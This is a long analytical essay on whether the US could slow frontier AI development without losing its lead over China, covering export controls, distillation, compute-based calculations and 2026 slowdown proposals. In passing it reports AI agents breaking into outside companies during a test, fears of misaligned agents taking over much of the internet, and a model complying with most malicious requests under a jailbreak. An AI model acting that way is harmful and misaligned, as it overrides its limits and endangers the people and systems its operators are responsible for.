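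A follower with $150 million and a suitable cluster would still need to know how to use them. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits Tadepalli's account. Anthropic can train a frontier model cheaply because it has already paid for the experiments that showed it how. If its methods became public, a follower might be able to catch up with a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Otherwise, the follower would have to repeat many of the experiments, and the low cost of the final run would help it much less.

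The claim that followers close in is therefore strongest for a rich company only a few months behind, especially if the leader's models stay on sale, and weakest for a small developer that hopes to move beyond the frontier alone. McCandlish's remarks, as IT之家 reports them, suggest that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow. A follower whose own AI was good at this research would then depend less on the leader's ideas, though it would still need chips for its experiments.

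### Many firms in two countries

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each stage of the AI supply chain is, from minerals to finished models, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. This index, the standard measure in competition policy, is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. It is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and 1,000 when ten firms have equal shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same level of concentration. US authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

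| What the index measures | Index | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer (2025) | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of frontier models, by provider (July 2026) | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Frontier models released, by country (2023) | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Frontier models released, by country (2026, provisional) | 5,539 | 1.8 |

This market is unusually competitive when measured by firm but highly concentrated when measured by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models. In 2025, a complete year, American and Chinese organisations released 147 of the 164 models in the sample, which gives a concentration index of roughly 4,000, equivalent to two and a half countries with equal shares.

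The developer index also counts releases, so a company several months behind counts as much as the leader if it releases as many models. The index is a better guide to how widely advanced AI has spread than to how many companies are at the frontier. The usage figure comes from one service, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, and its customers may not be typical.

Further up the supply chain, a few suppliers dominate. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processors into AI chips, which gives that market a concentration index of 8,100. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so its market scores about 10,000. Arbel and Tokson say these markets are more concentrated than the one for AI models because making the machines takes huge factories and practical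 knowledge that is hard to write down, so leads last for decades, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, online access and hiring.

A government that wanted to slow AI by restricting chips would therefore have to deal with only a few suppliers, but slowing the spread of algorithms would involve some twenty developers and every employee who might leave them for a competitor.

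## Chinese developers and the American lead

The United States has already tried to slow only the followers. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits Chinese companies' compute and leaves American companies free to buy all the chips they can. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower 6 units apart, slowing only the follower widened the gap, but the real gap shrank. In 2023 Chinese researchers estimated that their language models were two or three years behind American ones, and most estimates for late 2026 are between four and nine months.

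If Chinese developers gained ground while the US was holding them back, they should gain more once American developers slow down, which seems to weaken the case for slowing. But part of their progress came from American models, chips and methods, and they would lose some of that help if American developers produced nothing new to copy.

### What the export controls did

The controls cover AI chips, the machines that make them, and Chinese companies' use of foreign chip factories. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, describes the main steps up to April 2025 and a long series of their failures. The table adds some later changes.

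| Date | American step | What went wrong, or came next |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Limits on exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines | Blacklisted companies later built literal bridges to buildings that could still receive other advanced equipment |
| October 2022 | Ban on the best AI chips | Nvidia altered two chips slightly and kept selling them as the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Ban on those two chips | The H20, a chip suited to running models, stayed legal |
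| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | The plan had leaked in July, and Chinese firms stockpiled enough for years |
| January 2025 | Stricter rules for chip factories | Huawei already had about 3 million chip dies from TSMC, through a front company |
| April 2025 | Stop to H20 sales | The government reversed it in July |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the stronger H200 | This loosened the controls |

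The TSMC leak was by far the largest of the early failures. RAND estimates that it involved about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s, while even high estimates of smuggling usually ran to tens of thousands of chips. As of May 2026, US law also still covered only the sale of chips, not their remote use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill.

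Even with these holes, China has much less compute than the United States. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* estimates that the United States has about seven times as much, and RAND puts it at ten times. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

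The controls aren't the only reason for this. Chinese companies also have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Microsoft's figure is four or five times Alibaba's planned yearly average. Chinese developers would probably still be short of compute if the US dropped every restriction, though less so.

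RAND argues that such a large handicap did not widen the gap because the controls affect a whole industry more than any one training run. A country with a tenth of the compute can still give a single important project what it needs, but it has less left for experiments, serving customers, and keeping multiple companies at the frontier. The prediction that fewer companies could stay at the frontier has not held up well so far. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reported in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at China's own frontier, and by September 2026 four of them were within a year of the world's best score.

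RAND also expected the controls to hurt more as training runs grew. In March 2024, the think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a frontier training run in late 2026 would use nearly 80 times as much compute as GPT-4, or more than 10²⁷ operations. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶. A Chinese company can manage a training run of that size, although it can run far fewer experiments.

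### DeepSeek

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 convinced many people that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model trained with about a sixth of the compute that outsiders attribute to GPT-4. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Futurism, says that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* more cautiously puts DeepSeek close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks.

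DeepSeek's R1 is weak evidence against export controls in general. RAND attributes DeepSeek's rise to the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia could sell to China only because of errors in the 2022 rules. DeepSeek did use its chips efficiently, but it published much of its method. A published technique that doubles what DeepSeek gets from a chip can do the same for OpenAI, which has many more chips.

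R1 also did not lead to Chinese models overtaking American ones. RAND wrote in April 2025 that China would probably match American capability that year, but Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, still trailed the best American models when CAISI tested it in November.

### The gap in late 2026

Estimates now range from about three months to nine, and much of the spread comes from what people measure.

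DeepSeek estimated in its own paper that its V4 model, released in April 2026, was three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of which DeepSeek could not have trained on. A developer that tunes its models to well-known tests will look closer to the frontier on those tests than on private ones, so CAISI's figure deserves more weight.

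The same problem arose in July with Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 wrote that K3's headline scores, taken at face value, suggested it had caught up with models a few weeks old, but did not believe that it had. An American and British government assessment put K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capability, although CAISI warned of a wide margin of error because the figure rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire puts the overall lag at six to eight months.

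Unreleased models also affect estimates of the American lead. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* first puts the gap at under two months, based on the release dates of Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It then raises the estimate to about six months because Anthropic already had the much stronger Mythos in February.

Later figures are similar. In October, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as its upper figure. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is at the low end. The same model scores 162 on the Epoch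 index, and a commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) calculated that an American model first beat that score exactly six months before K3.1 Pro came out.

Six months is a reasonable middle estimate, but it is based on how fast American developers progressed in the past. The lead is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 12 points more than K3.1 Pro. American developers had gained those 12 points in about six and a half months, much faster than the older trend of 14 points a year. A Chinese developer that could only match the older trend would need more than ten months.

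As with open-weight models, the faster pace makes Chinese developers' gains look larger than they are. At the 2023 pace, a lag of two or three years equaled roughly 16 to 24 points, compared with 12 points now.

### What Chinese developers would do without a moving leader

None of these figures shows how far behind Chinese models would be if American developers slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that this hypothetical gap is what matters for pacing. It divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the US. The derived part includes several different things, and an American slowdown would not affect them all in the same way.

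| Source of help | What would reduce it |
|---|---|
| Distillation of American models | No new releases, or better detection of fraudulent accounts |
| Use of American models to do research and write code | No new releases, or blocked access |
| Stolen models and methods | Better security, or fewer new secrets to steal |
| Researchers who return to China | Little, though their knowledge would age |
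| Practice tasks for training, bought from American firms | A ban on sales |
| Smuggled chips | Stricter enforcement of export controls |

Chinese developers gain less from distillation and theft once the leading developer stops improving its models, or keeps its new ones unreleased and secure, but smuggled chips remain just as useful to them whatever American developers do.

Chinese developers may derive between a third and two thirds of their progress from American work. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and forecasts of AI, puts the current American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Chinese developers would therefore move at between a third and two thirds of their usual speed. The group's estimate is based on judgment rather than measurement. A calculation from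 compute gives a similar result. If a leading American lab's extra compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival's, the rival's own research should produce only 53 per cent of the American pace. Yet the gap hardly changed during 2026, so the rival was advancing at nearly the full American pace, and something besides its own research must have supplied the difference.

The share of copying is also assumed to be half in the earlier example of two developers 6 units apart. The table shows what happens in that example when the leader slows down, with and without copying.

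| Leader's speed | Copying continues | Copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Gap stays at 6 units | Gap grows to 12 units in a year |
| Half | Gap shrinks to 2.2 units in a year | Gap stays at 6 units |
| Zero | Level after about 8 months | Level after 12 months |

In the middle row, if American models are kept secure and unreleased, an American slowdown works like a uniform one: Chinese developers lose as much speed as American developers, even without an agreement. If the models stay on sale and easy to steal, the same slowdown uses up most of the American lead in a year.

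### The dispute over distillation

tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention among the forms of derived capability, because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. There is fairly good evidence that it happens on a large scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all complained about it. Anthropic describes thousands of fraudulent accounts that harvest answers from American models, and cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which China's AI labs depend. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data.

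The evidence on how much it contributes is weaker. McGuire points out that Kimi K3 often claims to be Claude when users ask, and that its language resembles that of Claude Fable. The claim to be Claude is weak evidence because a model can pick it up from text on the open web. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot launched K3, so answers from Fable 5 could have improved the last stage of K3's training but probably could not have shaped most of it.

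McGuire himself says distillation replaces only part of the training process. The White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips in Thailand as well as distilled data. The more those chips contributed to K3, the less difference it would make if American labs stopped releasing models. Anthropic says a company needs a certain amount of compute to distil effectively, so tighter chip controls would reduce the help from distillation as well as from the chips themselves.

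The accusers also have something to gain. American labs compete with cheap Chinese models, and a politician who wants more restrictions has reason to treat every Chinese success as theft. But Chinese developers have no reason to disclose how much they copied. The best test would be to measure how the gap between American and Chinese models changes after American companies have blocked the copiers' access for several months.

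### Parrack's calculation

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) makes the most detailed argument that the US could slow down without losing out to China. He assumes that pacing is a good idea for safety and asks only how much it would weaken the US as a competitor. Companies would keep selling their models under the kind of pacing he has in mind, such as a cap on research compute.

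He argues that the lead of a few months in research is not America's real advantage. Its real advantage is in compute, where it has about nine times as much as China. This does not make each American lab nine times as strong as its Chinese rival, because more companies share the American total. Parrack gives one leading US lab about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research can't make perfect use of extra compute, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he converts the 3.5 into research about 1.9 times as fast. This is very close to a square-root rule:

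relative research speed = √(relative compute), and √3.5 ≈ 1.87.

Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli uses, has an exponent of 0.45 on research compute, so the same 3.5-fold advantage in compute would make the American lab 1.76 times as fast. As AI takes over the work of human researchers, compute provides labour as well as experiments. If AI replaced those researchers completely, the exponents in the model would add up to 1, and the American lab would be 3.5 times as fast.

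With the square-root rule we can work out how much a US lab could give up.

| Share of its research compute the US lab uses | Compute relative to the Chinese lab | Speed relative to the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |
| 14% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The American lab needs 29 per cent of its research compute to match the Chinese lab's own research. That share equals the Chinese lab's research compute, so the figure is the same whatever the exponent. The American lab could use the other 71 per cent for safety work or for customers. Parrack also suggests running at twice the Chinese level, which would still let the US extend its lead.

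One actual proposal falls close to this line. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's total compute, and gives an example of a company that uses 64 per cent. If a Chinese lab also devoted 64 per cent to this research but had 3.5 times less compute than an American lab, the American lab would match it by using 18 per cent. At 15 per cent, the American lab would run at about 90 per cent of the Chinese lab's speed and lose roughly a month of its lead in a year.

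These estimates leave out copying, which changes the answer a great deal. An American lab would need 29 per cent of its research compute to match the pace of a Chinese lab working alone. But with American help, Chinese labs have been keeping up with American labs running at full speed, so at the start of a slowdown an American lab would need nearly all its research compute to keep the gap constant. That share would fall towards 29 per cent only as the help diminished. Parrack's version of pacing keeps models on sale, which leaves open one of the main channels for copying. His argument therefore depends on the security measures he also recommends, and probably on some restrictions on who may use the best models.

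### Three ways to lose the margin

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument, and his figures make it possible to see how serious each one is.

China might pool its compute while American companies, as rivals, could not, and this would greatly reduce the American margin. If the leading Chinese lab holds a fifth of China's compute, a national project would have five times as much as that lab. The leading US lab has only 3.5 times as much, so the Chinese project would be about 1.2 times as fast as the American lab, even with no American slowdown. Pooling puts China ahead of any single US lab whenever China's largest lab holds less than 29 per cent of the national total. Pooling would be difficult, because the project would have to combine rival companies, data centres in several countries, and both Nvidia and Huawei chips. RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best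 chips to replace 100,000 Nvidia B200s. If the US also pooled its compute, it would regain its full nine-to-one advantage, but each country would then have one national project instead of several companies.

The second danger is that export controls fail during the slowdown. If the American lab's advantage dropped from 3.5 times to 2, it would need half its research compute to keep pace, and if the advantage disappeared, it would need all of it. Chinese factories probably can't reduce the advantage that much soon. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. American policy could reduce it much faster, by granting export licences, doing little to stop smuggling, or letting Chinese developers rent data centres abroad. A one-year slowdown is therefore fairly safe from this danger if Washington holds the controls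 steady, but a ten-year one isn't.

The US might also lose its lead by accident. Estimates of the gap range from three months to nine, so a government that thought it was giving up four months of a six-month lead could already be behind. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. AI Futures Project answers that the US can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. On Parrack's figures, this would work if the deficit were small, because a lab 1.9 times as fast makes up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But he calculated that speed advantage for labs of equal capability. If the Chinese lab had better AI and used it to do research, that could cancel out the American advantage in chips, and the deficit might keep growing.

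Parrack also argues that parity in models would be tolerable, because the US could still run about nine times as many AI workers and put several AI defenders against each AI attacker. If China had 1 unit of compute and the US had 9, and each used 0.5 units for research, the US would have 8.5 units left for other work, 17 times China's 0.5. This argument is strong for economic output but weaker for cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Anthropic makes this point about its Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the lab could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone in the US had a comparable model for defence.

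### Theft, and a longer lead

*2028* recommends nearly the opposite use of the same advantage. Anthropic wants the US to tighten chip controls and stop distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its other scenario, the US does neither and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks this close race would lead companies to test models less before release and make governments afraid to regulate. It also doubts that Chinese labs would be careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When tested with a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, but the compliance figures come from CAISI.

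The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since a longer lead gives the US more time to work on safety. They conflict over limits on research compute. In Anthropic's account, more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so a lead in chips compounds into a lead in AI. A lab that caps its research compute gives up some of that compounding. But if the US never slowed down, the longer lead would give it little extra time for safety.

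Theft threatens the American lead whether American labs work at full speed or slow down to match China's pace. Parrack calls the lead functionally illusory if China can erase much or all of it overnight by copying models or secrets, and he doesn't think the leading labs are on track to be secure against a state. After a theft, an American lab working at full speed would pull ahead again, because stealing a model doesn't provide the chips to develop it further, while a lab that only matched China's speed would stay level. Stealing methods could have longer-lasting effects, because better methods would let China get more out of every chip it already owns.

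This is an argument for better security whether or not the US slows down, and perhaps for pacing as well. AI Futures Project suggests that slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security could leave the US with a larger lead at the stage that matters. As a hypothetical example, if racing preserves a six-month lead with an 80 per cent chance of theft, and pacing preserves a three-month lead with a 20 per cent chance, the expected lead is 1.2 months with racing and 2.4 with pacing, assuming theft eliminates the lead. The result depends on whether companies would use the time to improve security, because otherwise pacing would only give thieves longer to get in.

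### When an American slowdown makes two leaders

A short slowdown would not let Chinese developers catch up. Abu Baker argues that a one-month slowdown is safe if the three leading American companies coordinate, and even a complete halt of one month would shorten the American lead, which is probably about six months, by at most a month. A halt of a year or more would very likely let Chinese developers catch up, even with good security, because they would have time to close the gap through their own research. American labs could work at a reduced pace for years without losing their lead if copying stopped and the chip controls held. If their models were on sale and security was poor, the same reduced pace would bring Chinese developers most of the way to the frontier within about a year.

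The leaders can also plan to end the slowdown before they lose the lead. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a late joint pause, much like the one Stein-Perlman favoured, that would end just before a less careful rival passed the careful companies. The careful companies would still arrive first, but if they used their whole lead, the rival would arrive almost immediately afterwards, so there could still be two or more developers at the frontier at the start of the transition.

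The number of developers a slowdown would add to the frontier depends on how China catches up. If the Chinese state stole an American model, it could keep it for one national project. If Chinese companies caught up in the ordinary way, several would probably get close to the frontier, since four were already within a year of it in September. Moonshot published the weights of K3 within two weeks of launching it. If the first Chinese company to reach the frontier did the same, anyone with enough chips could run a frontier model. However, Anthropic sees signs that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

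## The calls to slow down in 2026 and who gains from them

In 2026 the calls to slow down came from inside the leading AI companies, which had carried on when outsiders asked them to slow down in 2023. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, more than a thousand employees of the leading developers signed a letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published two essays in favour of slower progress. These companies had the most to lose if followers caught up, yet many critics suspected that they expected to gain from a slowdown.

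### From OpenAI's pause to the White House Accord

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into at least two outside companies during a test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A later Axios article, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, describes a pause of only some frontier work. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that OpenAI was still pausing development of its most advanced models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

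The pause slowed one of the two leading developers, apparently for weeks. Even if OpenAI had stopped all research from 21 July to 3 September, it would have missed only about 1.7 points of progress on the Epoch index, at the trend of 14 points a year.

A week after the disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The letter had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September, when Leicht and Singer (2026) discussed it in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The signatories wrote that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. The letter asks only for the means of slowing down, so it would not slow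 anyone by itself. If governments built those tools and agreed to use them, the result could be a uniform slowdown.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step makes promises easier to check but doesn't slow anyone much. The second would slow American companies together, which from China's point of view is a leader-only slowdown, so only the third could bind everyone.

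Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. How much development would have to slow depends on how close those levels are. If they are two years away at full speed, gaining one year means going at two thirds of full speed, and gaining two years means half. If they are one year away, gaining one year means half speed, and gaining two years means a third. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet, so he may well have had the shorter period in mind.

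Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). But Leicht pointed out that the companies had not agreed on what to limit. They could limit model capability, the compute they use for research, or how they divide resources between research and products, and each choice would hurt different companies. He also thought that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer stayed out.

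OpenAI then dropped its planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a system acts as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, so OpenAI's customers got their next model perhaps two to seven weeks later than planned. Holding back a release slows a company less than pausing its training, because its researchers can keep working. It may slow followers more, because they get no new model to copy.

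On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this work. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

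The Accord is voluntary and sets no speed limit. Any delay would come from the time spent on audits and repairs, and would fall mainly on signatories that take them seriously. Of the developers within a year of the frontier in September, five of the six American ones signed (Thinking Machines did not) and none of the four Chinese ones did. The chipmaker Nvidia also signed. How much the Accord reduces racing depends partly on whether each company expects its rivals to keep to it. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed but told reporters it was only a start.

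### Amodei's proposed wait

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His most concrete proposed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger new model help build the next one.

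This would delay research by less than 60 to 90 days, since the company could carry on with its old model in the meantime. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the company does the work that it could have done in *w*/*s* days with the new model, so

time lost = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*).

| How much the new model speeds up research | Loss from a 60-day wait | Loss from a 90-day wait |
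|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule slows progress only a little while AI contributes little to research. It slows progress most in an intelligence explosion, when each model greatly speeds up research and new models arrive quickly. A company that built two models a year, each doubling its research speed, would lose two to three months of progress a year. That would shrink the American lead over China by a third to a half, if Chinese developers didn't wait and their own progress didn't suffer.

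The law's effect also depends on which model a new one must be much stronger than before its developer has to wait. If it is the developer's own previous model, every developer under the law has to wait. If it is the best model anywhere, only a developer that advances the frontier has to wait, and its American rivals gain on it as well.

### The objection that China would not pause

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the US administration's main objection in early September, a few days before Amodei's first essay. According to Axios, he said the US could not pause because the Chinese would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". China's foreign ministry soon dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering, which gave Bessent's argument some support.

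Singer thought this reaction reflected Chinese fears of American containment, and that China's position might change if its companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. By November the White House had begun to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step that Amodei could cite. It is still far from an agreement on the pace of AI development. Singer called the science of verification nascent, and nobody has yet shown that either country could verify such an agreement.

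Bessent's objection is stronger against a long American halt than against a short wait, which would use up only part of the lead. A badly timed slowdown might well let China catch up, but Bessent said he feared China pulling ahead. To do that, China would have to keep gaining after it caught up, with much less compute and without better American models to copy, while American companies failed to speed up again. Amodei's plan keeps the export controls that make this unlikely.

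### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

Other critics predicted the opposite. In September, National Public Radio reported fears that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the frontier companies while many others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). On this view, the leaders would use safety rules to keep everyone else out.

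In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) suspects that AI companies talk about superintelligence to get the government's permission to stop competing, and its protection from China. He reasons that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so a company that releases a better model takes its rivals' customers. Each company therefore has to keep paying for new models and can't settle down to profit from the last one. An agreement to stop competing would free them all from this, but it would break antitrust law, and customers could still turn to Chinese open-weight models.

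David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, according to a December 2026 Axios article, *AI leaders beg*. Sacks had welcomed the Accord in September and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The two positions are consistent if his objection is to binding law, but the Accord also lets the leaders help write standards for their own industry. Karpf's criticism applies to both the plan and the Accord. He is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is sincere, and he agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the company winning the race should set its speed.

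A slowdown could keep newcomers out in several ways, most simply by raising costs. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic, which spends billions of dollars on compute every quarter, could easily afford them, but a start-up with an annual budget of $100 million would lose a fifth of it. The newsletter AI Frontiers similarly argues that a big company's lawyers can handle differing state AI laws, but that these laws cost a start-up proportionally much more. A licensing requirement could be a harder barrier, since a regulator could refuse a licence however much the newcomer was willing to pay. A limit on the size of training runs could stop a rich newcomer from using more compute to make up for its inexperience.

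The usual reply is to exempt small developers. New York, for instance, limited its proposals to the largest frontier models, and Amodei addresses his demands only to frontier companies. With such an exemption, a company would have to pay the $20 million only once it was near the frontier, when it would probably be spending enough on research to afford it.

The exemption has to use the right measure, though. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, so a regulator would have to either lower it and cover smaller companies too, or use another measure, such as total research spending. No exemption for small companies helps a newcomer that is ready to overtake the leaders but has to wait for permission.

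Doctorow's premise that customers can easily switch also counts against the theory that the leaders would profit from a limit on capability. If it is right, the limit would hurt the leaders as soon as others reached it, because everyone would be selling much the same product and prices would fall. The leaders would gain from a freeze only if something else kept followers away, such as licences or a ban on Chinese models. So whether the leaders gain depends more on the details of a law than on whether it slows them down.

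The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the theory neatly either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including in Massachusetts. If OpenAI expected such audits to protect it from newcomers, it should have supported them. It may have thought audits would burden it more than its rivals, or it may dislike regulation written by others.

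The critics have better evidence in Amodei's first essay, where he promises that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies afraid of losing ground to those that didn't slow down, but a start-up could read it as a promise that the leaders would stay in front. Amodei answers in the second essay that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a leader that slowed down would presumably ease the pressure on others.

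Antitrust is the most difficult part. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. Without that support, each company has to slow down alone and risks being overtaken, but granting it would let the largest companies limit competition with one another. An antitrust exemption that covered only safety measures and let any developer join on the same terms would reduce this problem but not remove it, because an agreement on the speed of research is also an agreement on how fast products improve.

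### How both predictions could come true

The first prediction is mainly about companies a few months behind the leaders, and the second is about companies further behind. In the September figures, Anthropic and OpenAI were within three months of the best score, and Google, xAI, Moonshot and Alibaba were within six. If a rule delayed only Anthropic and OpenAI by three months, six developers would be within three months of the best score instead of two. If the rule delayed every American developer by three months, only Moonshot and Alibaba would gain ground, bringing the total to four.

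The same law could make it so expensive or uncertain to start a frontier company that nobody new tried. Investors might not fund a start-up if a regulator could block its most important training run. The law would then produce a tighter group at the front and fewer companies behind it. The tighter group is the bigger concern for people who fear a race, and the lack of new companies is the bigger one for people who fear that a few companies will become too powerful.

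A legislator could try to avoid either effect. Exempting small developers makes it easier for newcomers to enter but does not reduce bunching. Better security against theft and copying reduces bunching but also hinders newcomers, who depend even more than established followers on learning from the leaders. A law that did both would slow the followers' copying while still letting a company with its own ideas and money try to reach the frontier.

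### Who gained ground from July to December

The second half of 2026 gives a little evidence about the first prediction. OpenAI paused some training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models that year. The scores below are from the Epoch index.

| Date | Model | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | about 157 | About 5 points behind Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | First |
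| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 166, later 169 | First |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | First, by 5 points |
| By 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | Level with Fable 5.2 |
| Early December | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 162 | 12 points behind |

OpenAI went from second place to first just after its pause. Anthropic passed it in November, but OpenAI caught up within about a week. If the pause or the shelved model set OpenAI back, the setback was brief.

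Moonshot improved by about 5 points between July and December, close to the old trend, but the frontier improved much faster, and the gap in points more than doubled. Moonshot's lag in months grew by less, because a faster frontier gains the same number of points in less time.

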